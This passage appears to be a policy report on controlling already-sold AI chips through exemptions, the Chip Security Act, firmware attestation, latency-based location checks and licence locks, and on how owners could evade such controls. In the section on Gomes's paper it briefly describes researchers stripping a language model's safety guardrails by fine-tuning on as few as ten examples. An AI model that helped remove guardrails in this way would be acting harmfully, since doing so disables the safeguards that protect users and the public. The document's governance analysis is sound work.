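The investor Michael Burry estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, Ma reports. Nvidia defends the industry's depreciation periods of four to six years. According to *GPU Useful Life*, Google and Microsoft lengthened their periods from four years to six in 2023, while Amazon shortened its period for some servers from six years to five in 2025. Amazon also recorded $920 million of extra depreciation for equipment it retired early. Its six-year forecast had therefore been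 too long for some machines, but these accounting figures are weak evidence of when a chip will fail.

Mihir Kshirsagar made a more substantial argument for short economic lives in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025). Newer chips do more work per watt, and many data centres can't get more electricity. An owner with a fixed power supply may therefore earn more by replacing an old chip, even if it is still profitable. Kshirsagar also doubted that the second-hand market could absorb all the old chips, since buyers need suitable buildings, cooling and expertise. At the time, H100s rented for about $2.10 an hour, down from a peak of more than $8. He expected them to become uneconomic in power-limited data centres once Nvidia's Blackwell chips were plentiful.

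According to Jouppi and colleagues, Google's 2025 training chip does about 30 times as much computing per watt as its 2017 chip, or about 15 times as much if both use 16-bit numbers. But the cost of electricity alone is rarely a reason to switch off an H100. With its share of the server and cooling, an H100 uses about one kilowatt, which costs 10 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even with staff and building costs, the total is well below $2.10 an hour. Kshirsagar's argument depends mainly on a better chip being available to use the same power.

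Frontier developers move to newer chips sooner. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the last known top-ten model trained on it, ranking models by the computing used to train them at the time they came out. For the V100 and later designs, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Older chips could still train the same models as before, so a restriction with a fixed threshold would have to account for them long after leading companies had moved to newer ones.

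### Ordinary servers and household PCs

The evidence on how long ordinary servers stay in use comes mainly from accounting. Amazon lengthened its depreciation period for servers from three years to four in January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), and later extended it to six. A company has some freedom in choosing these periods, so they are only a rough guide to how long it keeps its servers.

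Dividing the number of PCs in use by annual sales gives a rough estimate of their average life, if the number in use is stable. If people buy about 250 million PCs a year, the 1.4 billion active Windows devices imply an average of between five and six years. Many last longer. Computers that can't run Windows 11 still start, even though Microsoft ended free updates for most Windows 10 users in October 2025.

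### How scarcity would lengthen a chip's life

Owners retire old chips mainly to free electricity for better ones, and a ban on new supply would weaken that reason. An owner who can't buy a Blackwell GPU has no better chip to run on the electricity an H100 uses. The H100's rental price would rise as demand grew, and repairs that used to cost more than they were worth would become profitable. For example, a $3,000 repair would take 125 days of continuous rental to earn back at $1 an hour, but only 25 days at $5 an hour.

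H100 rents rose 22% in a month, from $2.69 an hour to $3.28 in early September 2026, according to a Korean news report, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The report attributes the rise to a shortage of newer chips, which sent companies back to a model released four years earlier. By late November the shortage had eased, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. Rents for old chips therefore seem to depend heavily on the supply of new ones, which a ban would restrict much more severely than the shortage did.

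China's supply of AI chips has been restricted since 2022. Ma cites Alpine Macro's view that Chinese demand for them is "insatiable" and that the black market will keep meeting part of it. This supports the idea that buyers value restricted hardware more, but it doesn't show how much longer they keep each chip.

Titan is a better example of repair under scarcity. Nvidia had stopped making the K20X before the worst failures, and the laboratory first thought it could replace only some of the GPUs. By July 2017 it had 1,000 more replacements than at the start of the year, because people had found or manufactured extra cards. The laboratory also began scheduling large jobs on the more reliable GPUs and small jobs on the old ones. It kept Titan running for two more years. A smuggler would lack the advantages of a government laboratory with Nvidia's help, but anyone can move parts between machines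 and give weak chips easier work.

Software can also make an old chip more useful. Alpine Macro estimates that later software raised the A100's performance to two or three times its original level.

The scarcity effect would be strongest if a government stopped the sale of new chips but let people use old ones freely. If it also banned unlicensed use of the old chips, law-abiding owners would have less reason to maintain them. People evading the ban would still want the chips and might be able to buy them for less.

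### What could shorten it

Spare parts are the most obvious weakness. IBM's reliance on vendor repairs suggests that a ban on parts and servicing would put some machines out of use fairly quickly. Owners could take parts from broken servers to keep the rest running, but the total would shrink. The differences between positions on Titan suggest that heat would add to the losses in a hidden cluster with poor cooling. Its builders could compensate by running the chips more slowly.

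Ageing also disrupts large jobs before most individual chips fail. Zimmer and colleagues calculated that a job on 4,000 of Titan's GPUs would average 57 hours between failures if all the GPUs were stable replacements, but only 11 hours if all were old. Better software can recover some of the lost time. At about 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80% by letting most of the cluster continue while one part restarted. An evader with a few hundred GPUs would have much less trouble, because jobs on fewer chips are interrupted less often.

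Higher electricity prices would mostly affect commercial owners. At $1 per kilowatt-hour, ten times the price assumed above, an H100 would cost about $1 an hour to power. That would make many lawful uses unprofitable, but a government or criminal group with a strong reason to train a forbidden model might still pay it.

A chip that loses software support becomes less useful only gradually. Zeoli notes that Microsoft's cloud withdrew the V100 after eight years, and that both Microsoft and Google withdrew the older K80 after about seven, though the chips still worked. When Nvidia leaves a chip out of a new version of CUDA, existing copies of the old version still run. But the owner misses later security fixes and may have to adapt new AI programs by hand, which gets harder as the old software ages. This would trouble a small group more than a state with its own engineers. A TPU would be harder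 to keep useful outside Google, because Google designs the chips, their networks and much of the software for its own data centres.

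## Exempting old hardware and controlling only new hardware

Letting owners keep their uncontrolled machines is the easiest way to begin a restriction, and the main American bill on tracking AI chips largely takes this approach. It works reasonably well when the harm depends on what share of the world's computing power is uncontrolled, but badly when one hidden cluster is enough to cause the harm.

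### What an exemption covers

A grandfather clause exempts things that existed before a cut-off date from a rule that binds newer ones. The name comes from voting laws in the American South, which from the 1890s excused men from new literacy tests if their grandfathers had been able to vote. The drafters of such a clause must choose which event has to precede the cut-off, such as manufacture, sale or registration, and what will end the exemption.

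A full exemption stays with the object no matter how many times it is sold. Other exemptions end when the object changes hands, so the current owner can keep using it but a buyer can't. California, for example, lets people keep assault weapons they registered by its deadlines, but they can't sell them to other private owners in the state. An exemption can also expire on a fixed date. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required double hulls on new oil tankers but let existing single-hull tankers keep trading in American waters until 2015 at the latest.

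How an exemption ends matters for accelerators because large companies often sell them in working order. An exemption that ended on transfer would run out at about the time a chip passed to someone harder to trace. It would also give owners a reason to keep old chips or sell them secretly. An expiry date avoids that problem, but the government would still have to alter, supervise or take the remaining chips after that date.

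### Why lawmakers exempt what already exists

The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that this covers movable goods as well as land. A rule that only limits how people use their chips would be less likely to require payment, but owners could still sue and delay the rule.

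Buying the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would cost $500 billion at $25,000 each. Used chips would cost less, but even half that sum is far more than most governments could spend on one policy.

Rules for new hardware are also easier to enforce, because a rule for existing chips has to reach every owner, including those in countries that reject it. A dictator could ignore the objections about property and compensation at home, but would still struggle to enforce the rule abroad.

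Exempting old equipment from a rule makes it more attractive. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set stricter standards for new power plants than for existing ones, which gave electricity companies a reason to keep old coal plants running. If a control made new chips slower or less private, owners would have a similar reason to repair old ones.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is a proposed American law meant to reveal when exported AI chips have been smuggled to China or another forbidden destination. In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a detailed version as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country.

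Existing export law defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's user or use within the same foreign country. The amendment therefore has no general exemption for old chips. It does not affect a chip that stays where it is with the same owner, but it applies when the owner sells the chip or moves it abroad.

| What happens to the chip after the rule takes effect | Does the June 2026 text require a mechanism? |
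|---|---|
| An H100 stays in a data centre in Texas | No |
| Its owner ships it from Texas to Malaysia | Yes |
| An H100 already in Malaysia keeps the same user and use | No |
| Its owner sells it to another company in Malaysia | Yes |
| Its owner moves it from Malaysia to Indonesia | Yes |
| A shop exports a gaming card | No |

For chips abroad, this amounts to an exemption that ends on transfer. Chips inside the United States, which has received 72% of the computing capacity sold since 2022, are fully exempt until they leave. A law-abiding cloud company in Malaysia would probably comply when it sold its old servers, but dealers holding smuggled chips in China would not, although their sales are also in-country transfers.

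The stock of exempt hardware would grow during the year allowed for writing the rule. If computing capacity abroad tripled in that year, as the world's total did in 2025, two-thirds of the exempt capacity would have arrived after the law passed.

The amendment lists several things that it does not direct the Commerce Department to do. These include:

- requiring mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or a geofence, which limits where a chip will work
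- requiring physical changes to hardware for location checks
- applying the section's rules to chips in the United States
- requiring mechanisms for chips that nobody designed or marketed for AI data centres.

The list means only that this law does not require these measures. It doesn't forbid them, and it leaves the department's other powers over exports intact.

The required mechanism could be a periodic inspection, a statement from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, or a signal that the chip exchanges with a trusted server to show roughly where it is, so it need not be part of the chip. An inspector can count a five-year-old server as easily as a new one, so technical limits don't explain why the amendment exempts chips that stay where they are.

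Another clause might reach some of these chips by letting the Commerce Department verify and record the owner and location of any covered chip that has been exported. The clause does not limit this power to chips exported after the law takes effect. But the department's accompanying power to demand information covers only people involved with a chip "being exported", re-exported or transferred, which would make it less useful for finding chips that nobody is moving.

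Senator Tom Cotton's original bill, the U.S. Congress's *Chip Security Act* (2025), was stricter. It allowed 180 days instead of a year and required every covered chip to have location verification before export. It also required the department to study ways of modifying illicitly acquired chips, which is the closest either version comes to retrofitting them. The June 2026 amendment omits that requirement.

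The chip industry resisted even the milder requirements. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them. Nvidia did not put this in writing, but at the end of November it announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software.

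Owners may also be able to evade inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, so owners may be able to predict them and move incriminating chips before inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the June amendment uses the same word and does not require surprise visits.

By 4 December 2026, the Act was close to passing. House and Senate leaders had agreed to put it, along with two other chip bills, into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill. The Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية reports in *الكونجرس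 يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* that the three bills had changed only slightly. The June amendment is therefore a reasonable guide to the law, though its deadlines and exemptions could still change.

### Machine guns since 1986

An exempt stock can remain in circulation for 40 years, as American machine guns have. In May 1986, the Firearm Owners Protection Act banned civilians from owning machine guns made after that month. Guns that owners had lawfully registered by then stayed legal, and they can still be sold if the buyer passes a background check, pays a $200 tax and gets federal approval. The federal firearms agency, the ATF, counted 175,977 of these transferable guns in 2016.

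Because the supply was fixed, prices rose steeply. Dealer and auction prices suggest that a registered M16 rifle cost around $1,000 in the mid-1980s and costs $30,000 or more today. Consumer prices have roughly tripled since 1986, so the rifle's price has risen about tenfold after inflation. At that price, hardly any owner would scrap a gun that a gunsmith could repair. The exempt stock has therefore lasted for decades, and it is still the only lawful supply for private buyers.

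Very few crimes involve these registered guns. Their high price presumably helps, as does the registry that the government had begun in 1934, which links each gun to a known owner. No such registry exists for accelerators, so a similar freeze on chips would start with much less information.

The larger problem has come from new illegal production. Small conversion devices can make an ordinary pistol fire automatically, and criminals can make them with a 3D printer. By the ATF's count, police recovered 5,454 of them between 2017 and 2021, compared with 814 in the previous five years. Nobody can make an advanced AI chip at home, so a freeze on uncontrolled chips should be much easier to enforce against new production, but evaders would have more reason to seek out old uncontrolled chips.

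### CFCs in old refrigerators and foam

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a treaty to protect the ozone layer from CFCs, gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam. It ended nearly all CFC production in rich countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010. The treaty restricts production and trade, so owners could keep equipment that already contained CFCs. The CFCs still in this equipment, which scientists call "banks", leak slowly as the equipment ages or when people throw it away.

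*Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts on the ozone layer and climate* (Lickley, Solomon and colleagues, 2020) estimated the banks by combining production records with leak rates and measurements of the atmosphere. It found larger banks of the two main gases, CFC-11 and CFC-12, than recent international assessments had suggested. If nobody recovered the gases, the leaks could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years and add the equivalent of 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Governments had exempted a stock whose size they didn't know well, and they would be doing the same if they exempted the accelerators that small owners already hold.

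Montzka and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018–2019*, estimated that about 52,000 tonnes of CFC-11 still escaped in 2019, nine years after the last countries were due to stop production. Some of it may not have come from old equipment. Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced around half of an unexpected rise in emissions since 2012 to eastern China, where new production was the likely cause.

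The treaty is still a success, because ending production prevented far more damage than the banks have caused. Each tonne of CFC does a similar amount of harm wherever it escapes, so cutting emissions by 90% prevents most of the damage. Governments could tolerate a leak that shrank over decades.

### Whether a shrinking share is enough

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) uses the Montreal Protocol to argue that AI regulation can also begin with new hardware. The paper concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Gomes proposes that manufacturers build remote attestation into all new accelerators, so that the uncontrolled share of computing power falls as the new chips spread. Gomes argues that governance "must govern the margin of new compute entering the ecosystem" but doesn't need to cover everything. Gomes accepts that much of the world's computing would remain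 uncontrolled for a substantial period and calls this "a genuine limitation, but not a fatal one". Export controls, tracking and inspections would deal with smuggling in the meantime.

The argument is strong where relative power matters. A company with only old chips will struggle to compete with rivals whose computing capacity triples every year. An exporting state that wants to keep another country a few years behind can also tolerate old chips there if it blocks new ones.

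The case for exempting old hardware is much weaker for dangers that require only a fixed amount of computing. Suppose investigators fail to trace a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. If the world's total tripled each year, the untraced chips would make up less than 0.6% of it after two years, but nearly all of them would still work, and better algorithms would let them do more. The low end of the estimates that Barnett collected is a threefold improvement in algorithms each year. Even at that rate, a training run that needed 9,000 chips at the start would need only 1,000 two years later.

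The risk that most concerns Gomes is that people can strip the safety guardrails from a model by training it a little further. Gomes cites a study in which researchers did this to an open-weight model and a closed one, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. As few as ten examples were enough, at a cost of less than $0.20 through OpenAI's paid service. Someone with a single old GPU could do the same to a small open-weight model, so controls on new chips would do little to prevent it, however small the old chips' share became.

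The comparison with CFCs also holds only if controlled replacements keep arriving. If a treaty stopped the production of accelerators, the old, exempt chips would remain the entire stock, as registered machine guns have remained the entire stock available to private buyers. Only breakdowns would then reduce their number, and half might still work after 7 to 11 years.

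## Adding controls to existing chips by software or firmware

Nvidia could probably send out an update that makes many of its recent data-centre GPUs report their location, and perhaps one that stops them running without a licence. Premise three, that nobody can alter the stock from a distance, is therefore too strong for these chips. But an update only changes a machine if the owner installs it, and people who want to evade a restriction have a reason not to. The premise is therefore close to true for smuggled chips and hidden clusters, and mostly true for household computers, whose owners can usually refuse or delay an update.

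### How a chip checks its firmware

Most modern chips use digital signatures to stop anyone but the manufacturer from rewriting their firmware. The manufacturer creates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign each version of the firmware. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but producing one requires the private key.

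When a chip of this kind starts up, it goes through roughly these steps:

1. A small permanent program runs first, either in the chip or in a security device beside it.
2. The program checks the firmware's signature against the manufacturer's public key. If someone has altered the firmware, the check fails and the chip does not start.
3. The program compares the firmware's version number with a minimum stored on the chip. If the version is too old, the chip does not start.
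4. If both checks succeed, the firmware runs and may check the next layer of software in the same way.

Chips often store the minimum firmware version they will accept in fuses, which are microscopic links that can be broken but not repaired, so the minimum can only rise. Engineers call this rollback protection because it stops an owner from going back to the old version after installing an update.

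Rollback protection does not constrain an owner who never installs the update. The minimum firmware version rises only when the new firmware is installed, so a chip that never receives it will keep starting with the old version.

### What a built-in key makes possible

Recent accelerators also contain a private key unique to each chip. Nvidia fuses this key into each H100 at the factory. A chip can use its key to sign messages, which lets a remote computer confirm which chip sent them.

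Remote attestation lets a distant computer check which firmware a chip is running. The distant computer sends the chip a random number. The chip calculates a short fingerprint of its firmware, combines it with the random number, and signs the result. The distant computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved firmware. Because the random number is new each time, nobody can pass the check by resending an old reply.

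Companies already use this kind of technology for ordinary purposes. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from a Washington think tank, mentions that Google remotely verifies chips in its own data centres and that some online games use a security chip in the player's PC to prevent cheating. But these uses are less demanding than a restriction would be. CNAS warns that designers of commercial versions do not typically plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

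Attestation does not restrict anything by itself. It gives someone else grounds to withhold a service, a licence or the next shipment of chips.

### Reporting, permission and limitation

Proposed controls on chips fall into three types. Reporting controls reveal which chip is in use and where it is. Permission controls stop a chip from running unless it has a current licence. Limitation controls let the chip run but limit its speed or what it can do.

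| Control | What an update could add to a chip already sold | What needs new silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Signed replies to servers that estimate the chip's location, if the chip has its own key | A built-in key for chips that lack one, and location hardware that resists tampering |
| Permission | A licence check in the firmware, if the chip can reject old firmware | Licence checks built into the chip's circuits |
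| Limitation | Caps that rely on the chip's existing activity counters | Secure meters of total computing, and fixed limits on links between chips |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. It rates locating chips through software as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering but no basic research. Hardware off-switches and secure meters still require research and development. Limits on the links between chips are "speculative" if they are built into the chips themselves.

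Limitation is the hardest of the three to add convincingly. The H100 already counts its arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data transfers, so new firmware could in principle cap any of these. Ansari considers relying on these counters the weakest approach to metering against a determined evader, because they were designed for debugging and never had to resist tampering.

A cap on speed could still slow training severely. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which a GPU falls to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. At that speed, a thousand H100s would need more than six years to finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP, instead of 23 days. Another proposal would limit communication outside an approved group of chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second, compared with 900 gigabytes per second between H100s in the same server. But startups have already trained models with up to 10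 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, so slow links may become less of an obstacle.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A server can estimate how far away a chip is by timing its reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply arrives one millisecond after the server sent its signal, the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away, because the signal had to go there and back.

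*D-GATE* (2023), a paper on restricting where people can use data, measured these delays from a data centre in Paris. The last column below shows each delay multiplied by 150 kilometres.

| Destination | Actual distance | Round-trip delay | Greatest possible distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring data centre in Paris | Very short | 0.668 ms | 100 km |
| Madrid | 1,052 km | 18.5 ms | 2,775 km |
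| Northern Virginia | 6,338 km | 76.6 ms | 11,490 km |

The maximum distance calculated from a chip's reply time is well above the real distance because light moves more slowly in glass fibre than in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and network equipment adds delays. A fast reply is still good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply could come from a distant chip or a slow network.

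Timing a chip's replies suits an owner who wants to prove that the chip is where it should be. Suppose a cloud company says a chip is in Kuala Lumpur. If the chip answers a server there within two milliseconds, it is no more than 300 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, because that round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds. The chip has to sign its reply, or a different machine in Kuala Lumpur could answer instead. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how several such "landmark" servers can narrow the location to a region.

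The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* puts the method's median accuracy at about 60 miles, while Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate of 20 miles at best. Either is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to reliably tell Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, which is across a narrow strait. Knowing a chip's location also doesn't reveal who is renting it over the internet.

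The cost is small for a company of Nvidia's size. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Researchers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that evaders could distort the timings or compromise a landmark server, and they recommend a register of chips and more landmark servers near high-risk countries.

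A larger gap is that the method works only after someone has installed a chip and connected it to a network, so it can't track chips during shipping and storage. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that an update should make it possible to locate Nvidia GPUs that have already left the United States. This would work for chips whose owners install the update and stay online, but not for missing chips that never received it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that retrofitting depends on finding the existing chips through owners' reports, intelligence work or whistleblowers.

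### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has begun to track some of its chips with software called Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (Reuters, December 2025) described it as an optional update that would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia called it an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for monitoring the power use, temperature and faults of large groups of GPUs. Customers could want it for those purposes alone.

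The software became generally available in May 2026. According to Nvidia, the owner installs a small agent program on each server. The agent collects measurements from the GPU, which signs them with certificates stored on the device. An Nvidia service compares the measurements with reference values from when Nvidia built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the owner asks.

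These signed proofs rely on confidential computing, a group of security functions that Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have had since the Hopper generation. Yet Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. It can monitor a Hopper chip's health but can't cryptographically confirm its identity and firmware. Reuters reported that Blackwell has more attestation features and that Nvidia was examining options for older chips. The H100 prototype suggests that at least some form of signed location report is possible on Hopper, so Hopper chips may eventually get attestation too.

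For now, it affects a large part of the stock. By Huang's figures, 4 million of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025 were Hoppers.

Nvidia gradually made the service less optional. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers" (younger companies outside the United States that rent out GPUs). It said the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by BIS. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Huang was to face Congress the next day over reports that Nvidia's most advanced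 chips had reached China.

Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia's announcement did not include a start date, a list of the chips covered, or an explanation of what would happen to a company that declined.

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about 1.4% of the 7 million that Huang counted, and the true share is probably lower because his figure excludes older models and everything sold since October 2025. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports chip tracking, cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024, which would be more than Fleet Intelligence now covers.

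Coverage could rise quickly under the new requirement, because cloud companies want Nvidia's next chips. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. Dealers in smuggled servers don't seek such approval, so they lack this incentive.

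This leverage would be weaker under a treaty that stopped chip production. Nvidia would have no new chips to withhold, though it could still refuse repairs, warranties and software. A government would have to apply most of the pressure itself.

Nvidia describes the Fleet Intelligence agent as read-only, so it can report on the GPUs it covers but can't slow or stop them. If a chip disappears from the records, an auditor who knows it should be there can start an investigation.

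### A licence delivered by firmware

James Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, has designed an update that would go further. Under his proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), an AI chip would run only while it had an unused licence from a regulator. Each licence is a small signed file with the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work.

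1. When the chip starts, the firmware checks that the regulator signed the licence, that it belongs to this chip, and that its number is higher than that of any licence used before.
2. The chip permanently records the licence number, so the owner can't use the same licence twice.
3. The firmware subtracts from the allowance as the chip works.
4. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until it gets another licence.

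Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. An H100 runs at nearly 2 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last about six days of continuous use. If a chip has no internet connection, its owner could email the chip's identity number to the regulator and load the licence by hand.

A chip must record which licences have been used, and ordinary memory is too easy to alter. Petrie suggests using spare fuses, but guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of them. If a chip had 100 spare fuses and each licence used one, six-day licences would run out after 600 days. To last eight years, each licence would have to cover about a month. A regulator that stopped issuing licences might then wait a month for the last chips to stop, or longer if owners had saved unused licences. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to generate a random number whenever it needs permission and for the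 regulator to sign it. This avoids the need to store used licences but makes the system more complex.

In April 2024, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, so both new chips and those already sold could have the lock within a year. The lock requires signed firmware, rollback protection and secure memory. Nvidia's published description of the H100 mentions the first two and implies the third, but does not show how much secure memory is free. Two years later, Ansari thought that licensing able to withstand a determined government would still require research and development, though a weaker version could build on existing security functions.

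Without changes to the hardware, people could attack the lock physically. Petrie argues that this might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The argument is fairly strong if the aim is to prevent large training runs, since an evader would have to unlock a whole cluster, but much weaker if the aim is to stop someone who only wants to run an existing model.

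Getting owners to install the lock is a separate problem. Petrie suggests requiring it by law or, if that is impossible, making the update a condition of easier export approval or a valid warranty. Attestation could then prove that a chip had the new firmware and could not return to the old version. These measures would work best on companies that want to obey the law.

### Off-switches in new chips

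A stronger lock has to be built into new chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small security circuits throughout each chip. Each circuit would control an essential part of the chip's logic and block it when authorisation ran out. Anyone trying to evade the lock would have to defeat most of these circuits without damaging the chip.

One circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The circuits would therefore take up little space, but a manufacturer must include them when it makes the chip.

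Petrie designed the circuits to stop the chip unless permission keeps arriving, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. Hidden legacy chips are hard to lock for the same reason, since someone would first have to get the check onto them, whereas a new chip could leave the factory with it built in.

CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to harden their chips' security. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If the hardware were ready in early 2029 and adoption took the full four years, the transition would end in 2033. Faster growth in chip sales would shorten the transition but leave the old chips unlocked.

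### What a remote lock needs

A lock on a machine already sold works only if the maker cooperates, the owner installs the update, the machine can exchange messages with whoever grants permission, and something prevents it from running old firmware. The table applies these conditions to three kinds of hardware.

| Condition | Data-centre GPU, such as the H100 | Gaming card | Ordinary CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
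| The maker cooperates | Likely if the US government orders Nvidia to | Likely under the same order, with more public resistance | Needs Intel or AMD and often many computer makers |
| The owner installs it | Likely for large cloud companies, unlikely for smugglers | Many players update, but others keep old software | Often automatic on home PCs, but owners can usually refuse |
| The device can exchange messages | Usually, though a hidden cluster may stay offline | Usually | Usually, except for machines in storage |
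| Old firmware can be refused | Yes on the H100, after the first update | Uncertain across models | Varies with the model and age |

Large cloud companies meet all four conditions for their H100s, and a firmware licence could probably control those chips. Google owns most of its TPUs and controls their firmware, so it could easily install a lock but could also remove it. A regulator would need its own inspectors or a key that Google could not override. The same is true of Amazon's Trainium chips. Controlling Huawei's chips would require the cooperation of a Chinese company, and probably of its government.

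CPUs are less promising. Intel and AMD correct faults in them with microcode updates, which the computer typically loads each time it starts. An owner who controls the start-up software could leave out an update that added a lock. A regulator would also have to deal with many versions of the firmware, because so many companies make PCs.

Licensing a chip depends less on a network connection than checking its location does. An owner can carry a licence to an offline chip on a memory stick, but to check the chip's location, a server has to time its reply over a network.

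### PlayStation 3 consoles

Sony showed that a manufacturer can remove a function from millions of devices after selling them. The PlayStation 3 had allowed owners to install the Linux operating system and use the console as an ordinary computer. On 1 April 2010, Sony released a firmware update that removed this option, and gave security as the reason. Owners who declined the update lost access to Sony's online network and to new games that needed the latest firmware.

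That pressure worked on people who mainly wanted to play games. It had much less effect on the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which was building a supercomputer from more than 1,700 of the consoles. The laboratory could keep the old firmware because it did not need the online network. But any console it sent to Sony for repair would come back with the new version.

Sony was better placed than most companies to make a remote change, because it controlled the firmware and the network and could make old versions unattractive. But the people who used the consoles for serious computing were best able to refuse the change. Hackers defeated the console's protections by early 2011, and Sony later agreed to pay $3.75 million to settle a lawsuit from owners who had lost the option. The owner of an AI chip could similarly refuse a change if they can train a model without any service from the maker.

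### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia tried a limitation control in February 2021, when miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up the supply of gaming cards. It sold its new RTX 3060 card with software and firmware that roughly halved the card's mining speed. In May it extended the limiter to newly made versions of several other cards, but said it would not slow cards that customers already owned.

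The limiter is therefore an example of grandfathering rather than a retrofit. Nvidia regularly sent new software to its customers but chose not to limit existing cards. A government might have to compel the company to limit them.

By May 2022, about 15 months after the first limited card went on sale, miners had software that restored the full speed. This shows the risk of relying on locks when thousands of skilled people can examine the hardware at home and profit from unlocking it. It is weaker evidence about licences for AI chips, because the limiter had to recognise one kind of work and leave games unaffected. A licence check can stop all work, so Petrie expects it to be simpler to build.

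### New Secure Boot certificates for PCs

Microsoft's replacement of PC security certificates in 2026 is a better test of whether an update can reach a very large number of existing machines. Secure Boot, the PC's version of the signature check described above, relies on certificates, which are files that contain public keys and expiry dates. Microsoft issued the main ones in 2011, and they began to expire in June 2026.

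Microsoft sent the new certificates to many PCs through Windows Update, so most home users had to do little or nothing. Some machines also needed new firmware from their manufacturer. PCs running unsupported versions of Windows, including Windows 10 machines outside the paid or extended update programme, were not due to receive the certificates.

Microsoft advised that a PC without the new certificates would still start and run, but would miss later security protections for the start-up process. The company had a way to reach a huge number of household machines, but it did not turn off the ones it missed. A restriction would have to either turn off those machines or let them keep working. Many owners can also turn Secure Boot off in their PC's settings.

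This update also helped the owner. More owners would refuse an update that took away some of a computer's abilities, and news of it would give people time to disconnect their machines.

### The kill-switch dispute

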